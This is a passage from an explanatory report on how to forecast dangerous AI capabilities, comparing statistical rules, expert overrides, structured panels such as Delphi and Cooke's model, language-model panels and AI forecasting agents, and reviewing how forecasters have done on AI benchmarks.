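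Forecasters still need the correlation to be stable, and they may not realise when it depends on something that is about to change. Suppose past models trained with 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP scored about 20, 40 and 60 percent on a set of hacking tasks. The obvious rule is that each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. Developers then start training models on thousands of automatically marked hacking exercises, which adds 30 points and uses hardly any extra compute. A new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 70 percent, but the rule still predicts 40.

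Compute predicted hacking ability well only while developers trained models in roughly the same way. The rule now underestimates every model trained by the new method, so averaging over many models wouldn't cancel the error. Someone who understood that compute had helped by giving models more to learn from might have guessed that targeted practice would help too. A rule based on the hacking score would have been more accurate than one based on compute, because testers measure the score after training, so it reflects whatever method the developer used.

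Recht reports that statistical rules in other fields also lose accuracy quickly in practice, and that some medical risk scores have stayed unchanged for decades even though they became ineffective within years.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Because a rule can go stale without warning, forecasters need to know when expert intuition can reliably replace it. Kahneman, who documented errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein, who studied people with impressive intuition such as fire commanders, expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them.

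Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues, including some that weren't in the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting doesn't meet both conditions, because history is too complex to have reliable cues.

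Most professionals are good at some parts of their job and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail. The same is probably true of AI testers. Someone who runs hacking tests on every new model gets results within hours and could become good at guessing the next score, but nobody has had comparable practice at guessing which model will help a novice make a weapon. A panel may therefore include people with excellent intuition about one question and none about the next. Their confidence won't show which questions they are good at, because, as Kahneman and Klein warn, correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same to the person having them.

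Feedback can also be misleading. In one account, an early 20th-century doctor often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease, so his predictions came true. With AI, a correct warning could instead look like a false alarm if it leads a company to add safeguards and no attack follows. This would mislead a rule's author as much as an expert.

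Irregular cues don't automatically favour the expert. According to lecture slides from UC Irvine, rules tend to do better than people both when cues are weak and when the situation is highly predictable. This is plausibly because people struggle to use weak cues consistently, and their attention wanders when the answer is nearly always the same.

### The broken leg

Meehl's own example of when to ignore a rule is about a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays. Going by a table of his habits, he will probably go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows that should put the chance close to zero. The table doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to have affected his past Fridays.

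Broken-leg cases could easily arise with rules for AI. Suppose an expert learns that the testers of Model K accidentally switched off the software it needed for half the hacking tasks. Its score of 62 percent would then be far too low, making the rule's 30 percent forecast too low as well. If instead the answers had leaked into Model K's training data, the score would overstate its ability.

These are good reasons to overrule a formula because someone can check them and see how they affect the forecast, which isn't true of "This model feels different." Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice things a table omits, but he insisted on counting how often they were right when they said a case was special. If they did worse than the table on those cases, he thought we should ignore them.

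People also easily mistake a rule's ordinary errors for broken legs. Dawes describes a hospital that stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though, as far as he knew, nobody had ever found a clinician who did better. Every rule makes some mistakes that look silly afterwards, and an expert can avoid those while making more mistakes overall.

### What happens when people overrule a rule

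Some of the best evidence on this question comes from hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could hire whomever they liked. New employees stayed about 25 percent longer after the firms introduced the test. This mattered because the typical employee left after 99 days, several weeks of which could be paid training.

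The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. Managers made about 22 percent of all the exceptions they could have made. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. The firm later hired some of the applicants whom managers had passed over, which allowed a more direct comparison. Green and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed roughly 14 and 12 percent longer, respectively, than the red one. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4 percent longer, but that estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

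Hoffman and colleagues looked at output per hour for about a quarter of the employees and found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for better workers. They couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because green applicants turned the job down. The firms also didn't assign discretion at random, and the work was simple and repetitive. Private knowledge may be more valuable when the work is complicated, as it is in AI testing.

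Some experts can also beat a rule even when experts do worse on average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whom to release. The researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ten percent of judges beat the algorithm, while the other 90 percent did worse. Nearly 70 percent of all judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

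The better judges seem to have known which extra information was useful. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. Both groups had about the same number of years of experience, so choosing the most senior people to override the rule might not have helped.

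People may also be able to tell when a tool has malfunctioned. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied workers who used a risk score to screen calls to a child-abuse hotline. A glitch sometimes made the tool show the wrong score, and workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. This is the most encouraging result for overrides, and it is close to the example of Model K's faulty test.

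Violence-risk assessment has two ways to combine rules and judgement. In the first, a statistical tool produces a risk level that an assessor can change, a feature that *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk assessments* (2025) calls an override. In the second, structured professional judgement, an assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors and then decides, without an official formula, whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. According to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal*, supporters say this is as accurate as a statistical tool and more useful for managing the risk.

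A dissertation by Chevalier (2017) compared assessors' overall ratings with the total scores from adding up the same factors, using 69 samples covering 10,871 people. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant in only 8 samples. But the overall rating still improved the prediction when added to the total score. Among people with the same total score, a higher rating was associated with about twice the odds of the predicted outcome (odds ratio 1.96).

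So the assessors knew something that the total left out, but their own final ratings were no more accurate overall than the total. That makes sense if their extra knowledge and extra inconsistency roughly cancel out. It suggests combining the total and the final rating in a formula, as Dana and Thomas (2006) recommend in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*. They argue that clinicians provide information no table can replace, but that the final decision should come from a mechanical rule. In one of their studies, people's overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their smaller judgements.

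### When an override should help

Hoffman and colleagues model a manager who cares partly about the quality of a new employee and partly about something irrelevant to the firm, such as shared hobbies. The manager has some private information about quality. Better information and stronger bias both lead to more exceptions to the rule, so a firm deciding whether to allow exceptions has to look at how they turn out, not just how many there are.

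Whether an expert's overrides are worthwhile depends on the cut-off from earlier, F / (F + W), where F is the loss from a false alarm and W is the loss from a missed warning. If the expert sends models to review after a rule has cleared them, the overrides are worthwhile when the share of those models that turn out to be dangerous is above the cut-off. If the expert cancels reviews that the rule had ordered, the share of dangerous models among those cancelled has to be below it.

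Suppose a rule clears 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous because of some fact the rule omits. An expert overrides the rule and sends 20 of the models to review, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones. Most of the overrides are mistakes, since the other 16 models are harmless. Let W be the loss from clearing a dangerous model and F the loss from reviewing a harmless one. If W is nine times F, the expert prevents losses of 36F and causes losses of 16F, so the overrides are worthwhile. If W is only three times F, the expert prevents losses of only 12F, and following the rule would have been better.

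Now suppose the rule sends another 100 models to review, 30 of which are dangerous, and the expert cancels 20 of the reviews. Only 4 of those 20 models are dangerous, which is 20% compared with 30% of the whole group, so the expert has some skill. If W is nine times F, the cancellations save 16F on the safe models but lose 36F on the dangerous ones. An expert can be skilled enough to add reviews but not to cancel them.

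This is a reason to make reviews easy to add and hard to cancel, at least when missed warnings are much worse than false alarms. One person with a plausible concern might be enough to start a review. Cancelling one might require a specific fact that others can verify, such as proof that the test answers had leaked.

The rate of overrides also provides a rough check before any outcomes are known. If facts the rule omits are decisive for about 5 models in 100, and experts overrule the rule on 20, at least three-quarters of the overrides can't be responding to such a fact. That might be acceptable if the experts are adding reviews, but it would be alarming if they are cancelling them.

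An organisation could in principle do what Angelova and colleagues did and find out which experts are good at overriding the rule. That takes a lot of decisions, and a panel that sees a few frontier models a year won't have enough for a long time. The record would also be lopsided, because a review that an expert adds will often show whether the concern was justified, but if an expert wrongly cancels a review, nobody may find out until the model has caused harm.

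## How do structured panels improve on ordinary expert opinion?

An organisation may wait years to learn which of its experts are good at overriding a rule. Averaging several experts' forecasts helps straight away, even if nobody knows who the good ones are. The five experts in the earlier example gave Model K chances of 5, 40, 55, 60 and 65 percent of carrying out a simulated attack. Counting only one of the two squares in the Brier score, the experts score about 0.35 on average if the model succeeds, while their mean forecast of 45 percent scores a better 0.30. If it fails, the figures are 0.25 and 0.20. The gap in both cases is the variance of the five forecasts, so the mean forecast always beats the experts' average score unless they all agree, although the best expert can still beat the mean.

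Averaging can't remove an error that the experts share. Suppose a panel is predicting when a capability will arrive, and each forecast has a shared error of b and an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. The mean of n forecasts then has an average squared error of b² + σ²/n. If b is 9 months and σ is 12 months, a single expert has a typical error of 15 months. Averaging nine experts' forecasts reduces this to about 10 months, and averaging a hundred reduces it to about 9. With a panel that large, the organiser would gain much more from finding the cause of the shared error than from recruiting more experts.

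### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, gives experts a chance to find such errors by exchanging reasons. *Scalable Delphi* describes the usual sequence. Experts read the same briefing, and each privately writes an estimate and the reasoning for it. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments for unusual answers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

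In Model K's panel, the expert who answered 5 percent might explain that they took "without human help" to mean that nobody could even start the program. Once the facilitator clears that up, the expert might move to 50 percent, which would raise the mean from 45 to 54. Or the expert might know about a weakness in Model K that the other four have missed, in which case the other four should lower their estimates. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior expert to disagree with a famous one.

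Experts may also move towards the middle of the group's answers just because it is the middle. *Scalable Delphi* analysed answers from a human panel on AI-assisted ransomware, where a measure of the spread fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds. A narrower spread can make a panel look more certain even if it has learned nothing.

IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a modified Delphi method that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adopts for AI risks. Hemming and colleagues described the steps in a 2018 guide. Each expert first researches the question alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts then see each other's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically,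 often with a simple average. The experts don't have to reach consensus, so a member with a good reason to disagree can keep a different estimate.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Delphi and IDEA usually count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median, a low value with a 5 percent chance that the truth is below it, and a high value with a 5 percent chance that the truth is above it. These three values divide the scale into four bands, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers.

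Suppose the test questions ask what percentage of tasks a model solved on each of ten unpublished benchmarks, and the true answers are 25, 33, 42, 44, 47, 52, 55, 58, 72 and 86. For simplicity, suppose each expert repeats the same three values for every question.

| | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value, median, high value | | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| Answers below the low value | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
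| Answers between the low value and the median | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Answers between the median and the high value | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Answers above the high value | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration score | | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information score | | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product of the two scores | | 0.155 | 0.116 |
| Weight | | 57% | 43% |

The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance alone. If s is the share of answers in a band and p is the share that should be there, the method adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four bands and multiplies the total by twice the number of questions. This gives 1.50 for Expert A and 6.22 for Expert B, which a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts into calibration scores of 0.68 and 0.10. Expert B scores lower because four answers fell outside the ranges, when only about one should have.

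The information score rewards narrow ranges. It adds up p × ln(p/r), where r is the share of the whole scale that a band covers. Expert B puts 90 percent of the probability on a fifth of the scale, while Expert A spreads it over three-fifths. Multiplying the two scores and rescaling the products to add up to 100 percent gives the weights. (The full method also sets the scale from the experts' answers and can exclude anyone whose calibration score is too low.)

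If Expert A gives Model K a 30 percent chance of completing the attack and Expert B gives it 60 percent, the weighted forecast is 43 percent, close to the simple average of 45. If two of the true answers had been 38 instead of 42 and 62 instead of 58, Expert A's scores wouldn't change, but Expert B's calibration score would fall to 0.002 and B's weight to about 1 percent. The forecast would then be about 30 percent. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, which stops experts from gaining much weight by being confidently wrong, but also makes the weights sensitive to small changes in the answers when there are only ten questions.

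### Do the weights help?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 studies that had used the Classical Model. Panels that weighted experts by their performance on test questions beat equally weighted panels in all but one study, but this was an easy test because the same questions were used to set the weights and score the panels. The researchers therefore set the weights using 80 percent of the test questions and scored the panels on the rest. The performance-weighted panels then scored higher on the product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies.

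The weighted panels scored higher on that product because they gave narrower ranges, though these were somewhat less reliable. On the new questions, their information score was about twice that of the equally weighted panels, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Someone whose main worry is a missed warning might reasonably prefer the equally weighted panels' wider ranges.

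Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) later used data from 530 experts and 580 test questions in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*. They randomly reassigned answers among the experts within each panel and found that luck couldn't explain how much the experts differed in performance. For single best estimates, the median of a performance-weighted combination of the experts' distributions was 65 percent better than the average of their medians. The median of an equally weighted combination was 46 percent better, so most of the gain came from asking experts for ranges and using them.

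Cooke co-wrote both papers, and the statistician Robert Clemen had argued in 2008 that performance weighting had no dependable advantage on questions not used to set the weights. Weighting can also make little difference in practice. *Scalable Delphi* revisits a 2019 study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, in which weighting experts by performance and weighting them equally gave similar medians for 2050 under strong warming.

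### Which AI questions could test the experts?

Old forecasting tournaments are one source of test questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from a 2022 tournament on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The 169 participants included domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in past tournaments. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. But the tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so it may not contain enough AI questions. The answers are also now public, so an organiser could use them to weight the original participants but not new recruits, who could look them up.

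A panel could use unpublished test results to check how well new recruits forecast. Before releasing a model's scores on hacking tasks, testers could ask the recruits to predict them. Within days, they could have ten results to compare with the predictions. They could do the same with simulated attacks and uplift trials, which are closer to what the panel will eventually have to forecast, but collecting ten of those results might take years.

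Ten AI questions may also provide much less evidence than ten unrelated questions. If one new training method raises every score, an expert who didn't expect it will be wrong ten times in the same direction. Cooke's calibration score treats these as ten independent mistakes and could remove almost all of the expert's weight for a single mistake. Because experts can be skilled at some tasks in their field but not others, performance weights also look more practical for forecasting benchmark scores than for forecasting harm.

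### Rating a risk and forecasting an event

Organisers can also use Delphi to collect judgements that nobody will be able to check. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts considered up to 24 kinds of risk and rated severity only for those in which they claimed expertise. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

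On average, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities at 21.5 percent if organisations and governments carried on as before, and at 12 percent if they made "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk. In the first scenario, they put the chance at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

It would be very hard to score these numbers as forecasts in 2030. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy, and experts may have had different harms in mind. A loss of $50 billion falls into a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". The researchers deliberately described pragmatic efforts only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies. At most one of the two scenarios will happen. The risks also overlap, since AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count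 under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

The question about Model K, by contrast, names a model, a test and a deadline. A similarly specific question about harm might be whether a named agency will attribute at least $100 billion of losses in 2029 to cyberattacks that used AI. That question could be scored, but it would leave out much of what worried the panel.

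Ratings can still help a government decide what to investigate first, though the order depends on how the organiser asks. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts picked their top three concerns, but twentieth when those with relevant expertise rated severity. The experts also rated who was responsible for dealing with each risk. Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data wouldn't settle.

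The panel's experts may also share an error. Saeri and colleagues chose them for their knowledge of AI risks, not their forecasting record, and note that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. But one tournament's definition of a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, so definitions could account for much of the difference.

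### Panels of language models

*Scalable Delphi* tests whether language models can replace human panelists. Its software gives one model five roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and has another instance of a model act as facilitator. The researchers hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it in a single round from the other agents' results. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other agents' results was off by 12 to 20 points, depending on the benchmark.

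Most of that skill came from recognising the agents, as the estimates became nearly useless when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, a situation that forecasters of new capabilities usually face. The panels were also overconfident, as their "plausible" ranges contained the true answer in only 39 to 80 percent of cases.

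The five roles provided much less variety than five people would. In the ransomware study, different roles using the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by only 0.5 points after seeing the facilitator's summary. The same role using different models still differed by 4.4 points. An organiser would therefore get more independent opinions by using several companies' models than by inventing more roles for one model.

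The ransomware study also has an example of shared error. The briefing gave a 30 percent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was only about victims who pay, but four of the five members in each simulated panel started by multiplying the two numbers, which gives $165,000. Averaging couldn't fix a mistake that most of the panel made. The researchers found the mistake by reading the panel's reasoning. They reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1's estimates were then within 6 percent of the human median. Reconvening a human panel for a second round might have taken months.

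### AI forecasting agents

Other AI systems forecast events directly, searching for news and data before giving a probability. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters on two kinds of questions. "Dataset" questions come from regularly updated figures such as share prices, and "market" questions come from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, looks up current information and combines forecasts from several models.

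A statistically indistinguishable result doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, because the test could easily miss a real difference. The one-sided p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the observed one would be common if the two were equally accurate. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already claimed similar parity for its own system.

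The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the newest AI systems had answered none of the same questions. The institute adjusts the Brier scores for question difficulty to make them comparable, but admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

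Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally work in teams and update often. It also objects that some market questions are really about statistics, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. These objections are fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. If discussion helps, ForecastBench compares AI with something weaker than a good structured panel.

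Another problem is that the systems can copy the market's price, which they are given for each market question. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), recalculated the scores of 527 forecasters in August and found that none reliably beat the price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters didn't either, so this part of the benchmark can't easily distinguish good judgement from copying a good price.

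In newer results, the forecasting platform Metaculus makes a new comparison each season between a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. A negative score means the bots did worse. They scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and, according to Metaculus, −1.25 in spring 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a latest score of −0.26. Both 2026 gaps are too small to show that either side is better. Four of the professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so including every bot was much worse than selecting the best ones.

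An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. AI agents can still fail badly. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) used 287 questions to test agents built on eight leading models. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than someone who always answered 50 percent.

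The evidence is weaker for conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on these questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but still trailed top superforecasters, and they were working on a better test.

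Safety decisions depend heavily on conditional questions. A company might ask how likely a serious attack is if it releases Model K, and how likely one is if it doesn't. Even accurate answers could mislead the company, because they describe a correlation rather than the effect of the release. Attacks may be rarer after releases because the company releases only models that seem safe.

AI agents can answer a new question quickly and cheaply, which removes one of a rule's main advantages over a panel. But adding them to a panel may not correct the errors they share with people. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, so a panel that combines them could still predict that a dangerous capability will arrive later than it does.

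## How have panels and simple trends done at forecasting AI benchmarks?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, mentioned earlier as a source of test questions, from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Specialists and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same AI questions.

Of the 172 questions, 38 have known answers. Three of those asked how well the best AI model would score on a benchmark: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) or QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

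| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts did better on all four, although even they gave each result less than a 50% chance. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column makes this combination of results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That exaggerates the difference, because whatever sped up progress on one benchmark probably sped it up on the others too. Even so, the gap shows that the groups' tie across all 38 questions is weak evidence of how they compare on AI.

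Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Making every forecast more optimistic would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but worsened these.

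The institute also scored two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

This is one of the few direct comparisons between a panel and a rule on questions that include AI, and the panel did not outperform the rule. But the institute points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" is almost automatically right on such questions, and it would have been wrong about all four AI results in the table. The comparison with the trend also pools every subject, so we can't conclude that the trend was more accurate than the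 panel on AI. It could have been less accurate on AI but more accurate on another subject, such as carbon capture.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially from AI. The two groups exchanged arguments for four months, with incentives to share their best ones, but neither substantially changed the other's views. Their short-run accuracy doesn't settle the disagreement, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

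The participants also expected spending on training to grow more slowly than Epoch AI did. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, a post about the tournament, compares their forecasts with the inputs to one of Epoch AI's models. Epoch AI used growth of 34 to 91 percent a year, while the superforecasters' figures imply 6 to 11 percent and the other participants' 6 to 20 percent. Over five years, spending would grow at least fourfold at Epoch AI's rates but by less than 70 percent at the superforecasters' highest rate. All of these figures are estimates, and few AI specialists answered these questions. But someone who expected spending to grow so slowly would naturally expect slower progress on benchmarks.

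### The AI Digest survey

A later survey did much better. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict where several measures would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents came through social media and a newsletter. About 73 percent said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. The group was unusually bullish, with half expecting that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Unlike members of a Delphi panel, the respondents didn't discuss their answers with each other.

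Five questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench measures machine-learning engineering on a scale where 0 is the starting code's performance and 1 is a human expert's. SWE-bench Verified uses real software problems, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Best score before | Median forecast | Result |
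|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model on the benchmarks where it had set a new record. Some people answered before the organisers added the o3 results, when the listed records were 55 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 2 percent on FrontierMath.

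On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 percentage points, while predicting no change would have been off by 30. So "no change" is a very weak baseline for AI benchmarks, even though individual forecasters couldn't beat it in the tournament. A fitted trend would be a stronger baseline, but the survey didn't include one.

Forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. From those explanations, Epoch AI suspects that many people relied on a general sense that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. A trend rule would have avoided both mistakes, but it would have avoided the second only because it doesn't account for companies'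 motives, and that omission could make it less accurate in other cases.

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the forecasters overestimated the score. They argued that companies were training hard for this benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that the score wasn't closer to 90 percent.

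The near-perfect RE-Bench forecast may have been partly luck. The result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have scored higher if tested. A few people also forecast an average above the achievable maximum of about 1.82, probably because they hadn't checked it. A formula with a built-in ceiling would rule out such forecasts.

Respondents who expected human-level machines soon predicted faster progress, at least on FrontierMath, but were no more accurate overall than those who expected them later. Recruiting only one of these groups would have produced about the same accuracy.

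### OpenAI's risk levels and other outcomes

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, which at the time could be low, medium, high or critical.

| Risk area | Change in question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | no answer, category removed |
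| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes |

If we count only one of the two squared errors in the Brier score, the median forecasts score 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12 on the three questions with known answers. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50 percent. Three related questions are too few to show much about skill, but the result is much worse than on the benchmarks.

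Most of the error came from the question on chemical and biological weapons. A model could reach OpenAI's high level either by helping an expert develop a novel threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters thought the first was too hard, and Epoch AI believes they were right, but they underestimated how much a model could help non-experts. The outcomes also depended partly on OpenAI, which decided when to raise a rating and made the persuasion question unanswerable by dropping the category.

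Forecasts of wider effects were too low for revenue and too high for public concern. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. The median respondent expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did.

A simple trend would not necessarily have predicted revenue accurately. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was already months out of date. Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew about 4.8 times.

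### Experts miss again on coding

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel tracks the forecasts of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists forecast how well the best model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

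The test was too small to establish that this was five years of progress in a few weeks. It had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the top four models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. An exact 95 percent confidence interval for 5 out of 15 runs from about 12 to 62 percent, so GPT-5.2's success rate on a larger set of similar problems could have been close to the experts' 14 percent.

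The forecast still got the score wrong, and the score was what the panel was asked to predict. Reporting only the median also hid wide disagreement within the panel. A quarter of the superforecasters expected much faster progress, with a score of at least 60 percent by 2030.

Panels have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks for years. In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, forecasters expected the best model to reach 12.7 percent on MATH by June 2022, and many considered anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. Sarma and colleagues report that the result fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. By the contest's second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, however, says experts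 underestimated progress more than forecasters did, so it isn't clear that either group is reliably better.

### Why steady progress can look like a jump

Benchmark scores are hard to forecast partly because they don't rise in a straight line even when the underlying ability does. This follows from the formula behind the capabilities index, σ(α(C − D)). Suppose the best models gain 0.55 units of capability a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and a benchmark has a slope α of 3. The slope and the other numbers below are invented.

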